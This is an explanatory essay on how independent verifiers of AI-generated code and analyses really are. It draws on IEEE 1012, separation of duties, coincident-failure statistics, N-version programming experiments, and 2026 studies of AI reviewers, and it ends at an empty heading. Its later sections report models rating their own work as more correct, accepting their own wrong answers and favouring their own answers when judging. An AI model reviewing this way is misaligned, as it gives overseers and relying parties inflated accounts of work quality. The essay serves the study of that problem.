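# Independence of verifiers for AI-generated work: identity, trust and validation between organisations

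## What makes a verifier independent of the author?

Independent verification means that someone or something other than the author checks a piece of work. Auditors do it for company accounts, and separate engineering teams do it for spacecraft software. It has become pressing for ordinary work too, because language models now write code, documentation and analyses faster than people can review them (Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*), and people increasingly use language models for the reviewing as well. A check is useful only if the checker can reach a different conclusion from the author when the author is wrong. That depends on what the checker and the author have in common, which is often hard to see.

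A small example is ownwords, a tool Rajiv Pant built, with AI help on the code, to convert articles on WordPress sites into plain text files he could edit on his own machine. He feared a conversion that "quietly dropped a paragraph", as he writes in *Building ownwords* (2025), so he added a second program that compares each converted file with the original web page. The tool's public description, which Pkg Stats' *ownwords* reproduces, lists this as "Independent QA verification", with an error if more than 15% of the words are missing.

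Pant later found a weakness in the code he had published, which he explains in *Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks* (2026). The checker has to find the article within the web page before it can compare anything, and the published excerpts of the converter and checker used the same search expression to find the article's end. If one block on the page was nested inside another, both programs could stop at the end of the inner block. The converter would then lose the last paragraph, and the checker would lose the same paragraph from the original before comparing the two. The texts would match, and the word count would show no loss. The current version of the tool uses a different expression in each program. Pant adds that this alone does not establish that either expression captures the whole article; for that, somebody has to write down where the article should end.

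### Terms, and a running example

The *author* is the AI system that produced the work being checked, together with its operator. The *artefact* is that work, such as a code change, a proof or a report. The *authoring pipeline* is everything used to make the artefact, including models, tools, prompts, accounts and machines. The *verifier* is the model, conventional program, person or organisation that checks the artefact and issues a *verdict*. It checks against a *specification*, a statement of what the artefact is supposed to do. A *relying party* acts on a verdict that it did not produce. A *shared dependency* is anything that the author and verifier both rely on and that can make both wrong at once. In ownwords, the search expression was a shared dependency.

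Suppose company A sells a payment library, code that shops build into their checkout systems. A's AI agent writes a patch for it. Under the specification, a shopper who sends the same refund request twice, perhaps because the connection failed the first time, must receive the money exactly once. Laboratory B checks the patch. Shop C, a customer of A, has to decide whether to install it but doesn't have the staff or time to repeat B's work. A's agent is the author, B is the verifier and C is the relying party.

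Suppose also that the patch identifies repeated requests only by customer and amount, so it wrongly blocks a genuine second refund for the same sum. B will catch this flaw if someone or something at B thinks of that case. A reviewer that, like A's agent, finds "same customer, same amount" a natural definition of a duplicate will probably let the patch through.

More checkers do not help if they all start from the same assumption. Pant shows this with two parsers, programs that read a list of tags from the top of a file. The correct reading keeps the tags in separate groups, but a faulty parser merges each group into a single string. When Pant makes the second parser do the same, the two outputs match exactly and both are wrong. He catches the error only because he wrote down the expected result before running the comparison. The check therefore depends heavily on the specification, which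 can also be wrong. If A's specification doesn't cover partial refunds, A's agent and B can both follow it faithfully and C will still get a library that mishandles them.

### Three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012

Software engineers defined independence decades before language models wrote code. The best-known definitions are in IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. An annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, as does NASA's software handbook. The standard is still in force, in an edition issued in August (IEEE, 2025).

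For *technical independence*, the verifier's staff must have had no part in development and should form their own understanding of the problem. In the running example, B's engineers would use the specification, rather than A's explanation of the patch, to work out what should happen when a refund request arrives twice. B would also use its own test and analysis tools. IEEE allows some tools to be shared, such as compilers, or simulators where a second version would cost too much. The verifier must then test the shared tool to make sure its errors do not hide errors in the product. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use are exempt from that testing.

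The exemption is harder to apply when the shared tool is a language model. If A's agent and B's reviewer run on the same model, that model is a shared tool on a plain reading of the annex, and B should test whether it masks the errors B is looking for. B could reply that the exemption applies because the model is an off-the-shelf product with many users. The 2004 drafters can hardly have had this case in mind, and their wording does not settle it.

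*Managerial independence* means that an organisation separate from the developer is responsible for the check. B chooses which parts of the library to examine, by what methods and on what schedule. It reports its findings to the developers and their managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. *Financial independence* means that the developer does not control the budget for the check, so A cannot stop an inconvenient test by moving the money elsewhere.

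An office can be managerially independent of a programme without being financially independent of it. A committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s describes an example in the National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the director of the centre and not to the Shuttle programme, so the committee counted it as managerially independent. But part of the office's money for verification came from the programme, so the committee judged that it was not financially independent.

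IEEE grades five common arrangements by how much technical, managerial and financial independence the verifier has. In the "classical" form, a separate organisation has all three, and regulations generally require this form where a software failure could kill people or cause a mission to fail. In the "modified" form, the verifier reports to the main contractor, which also does some or all of the development. This weakens managerial independence but keeps the staff and budget separate. An "integrated" team has its own management and money but works alongside the developers and may adopt their view of the problem. An "internal" team consists of the developer's own employees, preferably not the ones who built the product. An "embedded" team attends the same meetings as the developers, depends on them for staff, and has minimal independence of all three kinds.

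The weaker forms of independence exist because separating verifiers from developers slows feedback. US Air Force representatives told the Shuttle committee that the further a verification team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. When an agent writes a patch in minutes, a laboratory that takes three weeks to report may be no use, however independent it is.

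### Separation of duties

Computer security has a related rule called separation of privilege, which grew out of concern about misuse more than mistakes. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, includes it among eight design principles for secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command.

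The more common name now is *separation of duties*, which means that whoever makes a change may not also approve it. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A system can enforce the rule by defining roles that no user may ever hold together, or by applying the rule each time a user acts. At company A, the first method would bar every agent that writes patches from approving any, while the second would let an agent approve other agents' patches but never its own. Both methods require separate accounts and keys so that the system can tell the agents apart.

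This rule protects C against a rogue employee at A or an agent that an attacker has hijacked. It protects much less against honest error, because two approvers who share a false belief will both approve the work.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles comes closer to that problem. They advise designers to minimise the mechanism that several users share and all depend on, because a user who can substitute a different mechanism avoids the harm from a mistake in the shared one. They were writing about operating systems, but the advice applies equally well to a search expression in a text converter, or to a language model that author and verifier both use.

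### Four dimensions for AI reviewers

The older definitions assume that the verifier is a group of people with a contract and a budget. An AI reviewer may be just a second call to the same model that produced the work. Song has proposed four yes-or-no tests for this situation, each about the relation between the model that generated an artefact and the model that reviews it.

*Context independence* means that the reviewer has no access to the conversation in which the author produced the work. In Song's notation, the reviewer's findings follow the distribution P(findings | artefact) rather than P(findings | artefact, G), where G is the transcript of that conversation. *Temporal independence* means that the review happens in a single pass, with no memory of earlier rounds on the same artefact. A reviewer that takes a second look with its first findings in view is therefore less independent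 in this sense. *Structural independence* means that the reviewer is not subordinate to the author in a hierarchy, where it might defer to the author or flatter it. *Model independence* means that the reviewer is a different model, typically from a different developer. Song states that this guarantees neither different training data nor unrelated errors.

Song separately discusses a further choice, information restriction, in which the reviewer sees only the artefact, without the original request or the requirements. This keeps the author's framing of the task out of the review. However, a reviewer that has never seen the rule about repeated refunds cannot tell whether A's code obeys it, only whether the code looks sound.

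The running example shows that a check can have some of these properties without the others. In every row below, somebody could truthfully tell C that a separate reviewer had looked at the patch. The last column records whether the check has a management and a budget outside A, which is not one of Song's tests.

| Who reviews A's patch | Context | Time | Structure | Model | Outside A's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
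| A new session of A's own model, which A's agent starts and directs | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Another developer's model, which A's agent starts and directs | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| B, with the same model that A uses | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B, with a different model that also reads the transcript of A's agent | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B, with a different model on its second round, its first findings in view | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

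The table does not rank the rows, because a yes in one column may matter far more than a yes in another. Song's experiment tested how much some of them matter, but none of its ten conditions pairs a different model with access to the author's conversation, as the fourth row does. Yes-or-no answers are also a simplification. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) treats sharing as a matter of degree and notes that two vendors' models will typically have overlapping public text and code in their training data. On that view, the "yes" under "Model" in the second row means "partly".

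Song's tests and IEEE's overlap only partly. Context independence resembles IEEE's technical independence, which is meant to provide a fresh viewpoint, and structural independence resembles managerial independence on a very small scale. None of Song's four tests corresponds to IEEE's financial independence.

### Independence of organisation and independence of error

All these definitions involve two different properties. *Independence of organisation* depends on who employs, pays and authorises the verifier. *Independence of error* means that the author and verifier don't tend to go wrong on the same cases. People have long used organisational independence as a proxy for independence of error. With human teams, it was a reasonable, if imperfect, guess that a different company with different staff would make somewhat different mistakes.

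Each can exist without the other. In the third row of the table, B has its own owners, C pays its fee, and nobody at A can change its report. But B's reviewer runs on the model that wrote the patch, so it may well also treat "same customer, same amount" as a reasonable test for a duplicate. Ghanem makes the general argument that two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent, and so satisfy IEEE 1012, yet license the same model and share its blind spots. This may be too quick about technical independence, given the annex's rule on testing shared tools. It is plainly right about managerial and financial independence, since neither depends on which model a laboratory uses.

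Now suppose that A runs its own test program on the patch. The program sends two genuine refund requests for the same amount and checks that the customer receives both. It contains no language model, A's engineers took the expected result from the specification, and it catches the flaw that B's reviewer missed. For this class of fault, its errors are largely unrelated to the agent's. But A controls everything about the test. A can skip the test for the next release, run it on an easier version of the patch, or hide a failure, and C would have no way of knowing.

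C can learn about independence of organisation from contracts, ownership records and invoices. These documents don't show independence of error, which someone has to measure by comparing the cases on which the author and the verifier fail. As Ghanem stresses, independence of error is also a property of the pair, not of the verifier alone. B's reviewer may be a poor check on A's patch but a good check on a competitor's patch from an unrelated model, even with the same staff, fee and procedures.

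## How is independence measured, and why do separate checkers fail together?

Suppose laboratory B catches nine errors in ten. Shop C can rely on that figure only if B does about as well on the errors that A's agent makes. If B is weakest on the cases where the agent goes wrong, B's average record will greatly overstate how well it checks the agent's work. C needs to know the *escape rate*, the share of artefacts that are flawed and still pass the check.

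### From two error rates to an escape rate

Call each situation that the author may have to handle a case, x. A refund request that arrives twice after a lost connection is one case, and two genuine refunds for the same sum are another. Let b(x) be the chance that the author makes an error on case x, and t(x) the chance that the verifier misses the error when it is there. (The letters come from "builder" and "tester", the terms in Ghanem's version of the model.)

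On case x, the author makes an error with probability b(x), and the verifier misses it with probability t(x). If the verifier works without seeing the author's reasoning, it is reasonable to multiply the two, so an error escapes with probability b(x)·t(x). The overall escape rate is the average of this product over all cases, weighted by how often each occurs, written E[b·t].

C will rarely know that average. It may know the author's overall error rate, E[b], and the verifier's overall miss rate, E[t], and the tempting step is to multiply them. The covariance of b and t is, by definition, the error in doing so:

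Cov(b, t) = E[b·t] − E[b]·E[t]

Rearranging gives

escape rate = E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the verifier tends to miss more than usual on the cases where the author errs more than usual.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the correction can be. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard for both the author and the verifier.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
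|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Author errs (b) | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Verifier misses the error (t) | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Error escapes (b·t) | 0.1% | 24% | 2.49% |

Multiplying the two averages, 5.8% and 10.5%, predicts that 0.61% of patches will be flawed and pass. The true figure is 2.49%, and the covariance accounts for the other 1.88 percentage points. Out of 10,000 patches, C would expect to receive 61 flawed ones but would receive 249, of which 240 come from the hard cases. This can happen even when the producer and the checker share no model or tool, as long as the same cases are hard for both.

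### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem divides the observed escape rate by the rate that independence predicts, and calls the result the *coincident-failure ratio*. A ratio of 1 means independence. Above 1, the author and verifier fail together more often than expected. Below 1, they do so less often, because the verifier does better on the work that the author gets wrong. In the example the ratio is 2.49 / 0.61, or about 4.1.

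The ratio is easier to understand as the verifier's miss rate on the author's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors spread over cases in general. The author makes 580 errors in the 10,000 patches, and the verifier misses 249 of them, or 43%. The second rate is 10.5%, so the ratio is again about 4.1.

To estimate independence, the tester collects artefacts with known errors, some made by the author and some planted by other people without reference to the author, plus matching artefacts with no errors. The author's output gives the error rate and the escape rate, and the planted errors give the verifier's general miss rate. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each class of fault, with confidence intervals, because a verifier may be independent of an author on memory errors but closely tied to it on authorisation logic. The tester should repeat the measurement whenever either side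 changes its model, and should keep the test set secret and rotate it, since an adversary who knows the set can prepare for it.

Estimating the ratio precisely takes a large sample. Even with 100 of the author's errors and 100 planted ones, an estimated ratio of about 4 has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8. Someone also has to establish which of the author's artefacts really are flawed, and if that were easy, C would have little need for B.

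The ratio also depends on where the tester plants the errors. The definition implies that they should fall on easy and hard cases as often as those cases occur in use. Suppose the tester instead matches the distribution of the author's own errors, with about 31% on easy cases and 69% on hard ones. The verifier then misses 43% of the planted errors, the same share as for the author's errors, and the ratio drops to 1 although neither the author nor the verifier has changed. This second design measures only whether the verifier misses the author's errors more often than other people's errors of equal difficulty. A laboratory could usefully report both ratios.

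The ratio also doesn't measure how good a verifier is overall. A verifier that misses half of all errors at random, on easy and hard cases alike, has a perfect ratio of 1. But it would let through 2.9% of the patches in the example, which is worse than the correlated verifier's 2.49%.

### Why people who work apart make the same mistakes

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. When Knight and Leveson studied the method in the 1980s, the Airbus A310 already used a pair of separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg. Some engineers also proposed using two versions as inexpensive verifiers of each other, by running both on many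 inputs and treating the output as correct wherever they agreed.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams are not enough. Imagine the whole population of programmers who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. For two programmers picked at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this is

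E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

This is the escape-rate formula with the same function on both sides, so the covariance is a variance. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So when some parts of a task are harder than others, programmers who have never met will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The excess depends on how much the difficulty varies, so a uniformly hard task would produce many failures but no excess of joint ones.

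*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) uses the example of two emergency cooling pumps of the same type to explain why failures coincide. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably stressful for such pumps, so the other is more likely to fail than its average record suggests. Likewise, if one program fails on an input, the input was probably difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they tried plausible distributions. In one, a typical program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs make only one program in ten fail. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty included, it takes seventeen programs. If some inputs make more than half of programs fail, voting can reduce the failure rate only so far, because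 each extra program makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs

The standard experimental test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the study. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

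Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 that the test statistic implies if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so attending the same university doesn't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others. About half of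 all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that people may make many similar mistakes, or that the common mistakes may be the ones that survive debugging.

Knight and Leveson limited their result to one application and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that calculations based on independence overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

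The count of joint failures includes cases where two programs fail on the same input with different wrong answers. Comparing their outputs would expose the disagreement, so the count is nearer to an upper bound on the errors a comparison would miss.

### Choosing a verifier with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result depends on drawing both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Engineers call this *forced diversity* because the teams must work differently, not just separately. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two patterns of difficulty. This can be negative, so two versions can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

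Suppose the verifier in the earlier example instead missed 11% of errors on easy cases and 6% on hard ones, perhaps because its designers built it around partial refunds and other awkward requests. Its average miss rate would still be 10.5%, but the escape rate would fall from 2.49% to 0.44%, and the ratio from 4.1 to 0.72. C would see no difference between the two verifiers if it compared only their average scores.

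Such a verifier is hard to find. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded that diversity clearly brings some gain, that engineers disagree about how much, and that independence cannot be assumed. They wrote that somebody has to assess the actual dependence in each system, and that this is hard to do.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

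Coding agents make the 1986 experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile specification to five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. They then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

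At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. That is 3.7 times the expected number, while the students' programs had about ten times the expected number. The lower ratio doesn't show that agents are more diverse than students, because about three quarters of the 115 expected coincidences involve a single bad program that failed 10,469 times and so would often have failed alongside others by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, where fewer than three would be expected under independence.

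Most of the failures came from one geometric test. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that encloses them, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form a wide, flat triangle. Programs from different agents and in different languages made this mistake. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent.

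Ron and colleagues attribute many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. By their own analysis, though, the circle mistake is a plain error, not a defensible reading of an unclear rule. They also found an ambiguity about how to compare angles, close to where the students had gone wrong four decades earlier.

They also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. However, the one bad program contributes more than half of the 387, and the other 47 average about 173, so a good part of the improvement comes from outvoting that program. The groups that failed did so about 416 times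 on average, and never more than 419, which is about what one would expect if voting removed the individual mistakes but left the circle mistake.

This evidence still comes from a single specification, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts per combination. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. For every remaining pair of programs on a problem, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, chance predicts F₁·F₂/T joint failures, so two programs don't count as dependent merely because both fail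 often.

A relying party most needs a second opinion on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. On these, 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs, and the average departure from independence was also larger.

Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting remains in practice. A group of programs counted as reliable on a problem if its majority passed every test. On average, reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five, which is 43% and 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the shares were 27% and 24%. Mixing languages helped somewhat, but varying the prompt made almost no difference.

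The choice of models mattered far more. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain in groups of five. But even the most reliable pair scored 0.97, below the 0.98 that its better member, GPT-OSS, scored alone. Adding a weaker partner can reduce accuracy despite the added diversity, at least when the partner has a vote.

The study used self-contained contest problems and left out the largest frontier models. Its baseline also treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so part of the measured correlation reflects difficult tests rather than shared habits. The cause matters a great deal to B, because switching models will remove a shared habit but may do little about a test that is hard for every model. It makes no difference to C, since the errors go undetected either way.

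Failure counts can also hide a common cause. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs and found one problem on which 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most came from the same bad idea, which was to rely on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignore how the values were arranged. A low measured correlation is therefore weaker evidence of different reasoning than it looks.

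### Why more checks add less and less

The experiments above combine programs by majority vote, but a verification pipeline more often requires every check to accept. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses such a sequence of checks when some wrong items fool the verifier more easily than others.

Let α be the chance that a given wrong item passes one check. If α were 20% for every wrong item, three checks would pass 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that α varies from item to item according to a Beta(1,4) distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with most of its weight near 0 and a thin tail towards 1. Its average is also 20%, so a single check performs exactly as before. The share of wrong items that pass k checks is the average of αᵏ. For a Beta(a, b) distribution this is a product with one factor per check:

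a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × (a+2)/(a+b+2) × …

For Beta(1,4) and three checks, the share of wrong items that pass all three is 1/5 × 2/6 × 3/7 = 1/35, or 2.9%. The first check passes 20% of the wrong items, the second passes 33% of those that remain, and the third passes 43% of what is left after that. The pass rate rises because each check removes the errors that are easy to catch, leaving a growing proportion that this verifier tends to miss.

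Some wrong items may get past every check, however many there are. These would set a minimum on the share of wrong items that all checks miss. The last column below shows this effect, assuming that 2% of wrong items are of this kind and the rest follow Beta(1,4).

| Number of checks | Wrong items that pass if α is always 20% | If α follows Beta(1,4) | Same, with 2% that no check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
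| 1 | 20% | 20% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

Extra checks can do harm because verifiers also reject good work. Han gives an example in which half the submitted items are correct, and an average check passes 67% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted items that are correct rises to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty. In this example, the items that nearly always pass are more often wrong than correct, so a long enough sequence of checks eventually removes correct items faster than wrong ones.

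An operator can find out fairly cheaply whether repeated runs of a verifier fail together by running it twice on each of a set of the author's wrong artefacts. If m₁ is the average share that a single run accepts and m₂ is the share that both runs accept, the correlation between the two verdicts is (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁)). This is one sixth when the probability of acceptance varies across artefacts as Beta(1,4). If the correlation is near zero, further checks are worth paying for. If it is large, Han advises spending the money on a different kind of verifier. The wrong artefacts must be the author's own because a verifier can be excellent at catching other people's errors and poor at catching these.

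Measuring the floor takes many more verdicts. With five per item, an error that passes every time looks almost the same as one that passes 97% of the time. In Han's simulation, it took about fifty verdicts to separate them.

So far Han has tested the method only on simulated data. The theory also assumes that the checks are interchangeable, either repeated runs of one verifier or members of a family with the same blind spots. This assumption suits a pipeline that calls one model several times, but it fits less well if the pipeline adopts Han's recommended remedy of using different kinds of checks.

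### Six layers of shared dependency

Correlation figures show that two parties fail together but not what they have in common. To find out, Ghanem divides possible shared dependencies into six layers and proposes tests for each.

| Layer | What author and verifier may share | Proposed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public code, documentation, vulnerability databases | Disclosure of how far the training data overlap; marker data planted in public sources to detect poisoning |
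| Model lineage | Base weights, a common "teacher" model, architecture | Coincident-failure ratio on a test set; how often the two models agree on mistakes |
| Training procedure and vendor | Reinforcement and safety training data, evaluation suites | Ratio across vendors; blind evaluation that hides who wrote the work |
| Toolchain and context | Agent software, prompts, retrieval sources, scanners | Audit of configurations; harmless planted instructions to see which components obey them |
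| Method of verification | Reliance on a model's learned judgement | Ratio for each class of fault; a map of which conventional tools cover which classes |
| Basis of the check | The same idea of what counts as correct | Review of the specification by whoever owns the requirement; test cases at the level of the requirement itself |

The list helps in judging the claim "we used a different vendor." If B switches to another vendor's model, the training procedure changes and perhaps the lineage does too, but the public training data probably still overlaps. The specification stays the same, and so does the toolchain if B runs the new model inside the same agent software with the same prompts. The search expression that both programs in ownwords used was a toolchain fault, so changing the model would not have fixed it.

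B can audit its own toolchain and measure ratios without anyone's permission, but it cannot learn how much two companies' training data overlap unless they disclose it. Even then, overlap by itself does not show that errors coincide. B would do best to measure the ratio and, when it is high, use the layers to look for the cause.

Changing the verification method can help most with the faults the new method covers, as when A's own test program caught the blocked second refund. It does not affect the last layer, because such a tool still works from the written specification.

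Ghanem also conjectures that measured overlap in data, lineage and training predicts the ratio much better than the vendor's name does. Nobody has tested this directly. Nogueira and colleagues found that some pairs of models failed together far more than others, which is compatible with the conjecture, but they did not measure how much training data the models shared.

### One model as builder, defender and tester

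Ghanem is mainly concerned with a software pipeline in which one family of models writes the code, defends the running system and attacks it to find weaknesses. Ghanem predicts that all three roles will share blind spots, so the models will tend not to detect or test for the flaws they tend to write.

The evidence so far is partial. Ron et al. and Nogueira et al. measured programs that fail on the same inputs, and other researchers have measured models that judge the work of models. Ghanem calls the claim a hypothesis and states that nobody has yet measured all three roles together.

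Results for pairs cannot establish how often a flaw passes three parties, because that rate depends on how all three perform on the same cases. Suppose the worked example had a second verifier with the same strengths and weaknesses as the first, missing 5% of errors on easy cases and 60% on hard ones. If errors were independent, 0.06% of artefacts would be flawed and pass both verifiers. The actual figure would be 1.44%, and the ratio of actual to predicted would rise from 4.1 to about 23. If the second verifier were weak on different cases, the ratio could be far lower.

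Ghanem proposes an experiment but does not carry it out. It would start with pairs of an author and a verifier, which could come from the same model family, from different vendors, or from a model and a conventional analysis tool. The experiment would test every pairing on the same set of known flaws and estimate the ratio for each class of fault. Ghanem expects the same-family ratio to exceed 1 for security flaws, especially flaws of meaning rather than syntax, and would consider the hypothesis refuted if same-family ratios were indistinguishable from 1 across the classes.

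## Does a second AI model count as an independent reviewer?

Company A can get an AI review of its refund patch in four ways. The agent that wrote the patch can review it in the same conversation. A new session of the same model can review it without seeing that conversation (*fresh-context review*). A different model can review it (*cross-model review*). Or several models can review it, and A can compare their results. Each design removes something that the author and the verifier share, but in all four they still have something in common.

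| Design | Shared dependencies it removes | What author and verifier still share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review in the same session | None | The conversation, the model, the tools and the specification |
| Fresh-context review | The author's conversation, with its assumptions and justifications | The model and everything it learned in training, the specification, often the tools |
| Cross-model review | The author's model and its developer's private training methods | Public training data, perhaps a common ancestor model, the specification, often the tools |
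| Panel of models | Reliance on any single reviewer | Whatever all the members have in common, including the specification |

### What the author's conversation does to a review

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same piece of work in two settings, once as a follow-up in the conversation where the model had produced it and once in a new conversation where a user presented it. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all tended to rate their work as more correct and less risky in the original conversation, although not every model did so on every task.

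In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated them from 0 to 10. In a new conversation, they gave a patch that passed its tests a higher score than a failing one about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when they rated the patch later in the same conversation, and to 89% when they wrote and rated it in a single response. Ratings of bad patches rose more than ratings of good ones, which is especially bad for a verifier. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

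Telling a model explicitly that it had written the patch had little effect. The effect came mainly from placing the patch in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just written the patch. A company that tests its self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of other people's code will therefore overrate the agent.

### A fresh session still passes its own errors

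When a model reviews its own work in a new conversation, it no longer has the original transcript, but it is still the same model. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review with six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, and a fresh session of the same model then judged whether each answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

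Such a figure might only mean that the models were lenient with every model's answers. So every model also judged the wrong answers of all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. For example, a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors (odds of 1.5 to 1) would accept 78% of its own at a ratio of 2.32, and 93% at a ratio of 8.53.

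Hiding the proposed answer did not help much. When a model solved the question again from scratch, it repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify one visible detail that would decide between its answer and a rival answer, then had a fresh session of the same model look for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers to 39.5% on average.

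Some of the apparent favouritism in these results may come from the difficulty of the questions. A model's own errors fall on questions that it could not answer, where it is likely to be a poor judge of anybody's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by comparing a judge's votes for its own wrong answer with its votes for another model's wrong answer to the same question. When they applied this baseline to four earlier studies, about half of the reported cases of self-preference stopped being statistically significant. For example, a small Llama model had voted for its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' inferior answers. Switching to almost any other model will help with favouritism, but if the problem is difficulty, A needs a reviewer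 that can answer the question.

Recent models still show some self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average, with a mean gap of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smallest Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the model that wrote each answer made the gap slightly smaller, so anonymity offers little protection against self-preference.

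However, a verifier that passes or fails one artefact at a time may show less bias than one that picks a winner. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, probably because it marks harshly in general, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so nobody yet knows which of the disputed rankings were wrong.

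Explicit marking criteria don't remove the preference either. Ansari and colleagues found almost the same gap with and without them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar preference under such criteria, including on coding tasks, where it was strongest for outputs the judge recognised as its own.

### Song's comparison of review designs

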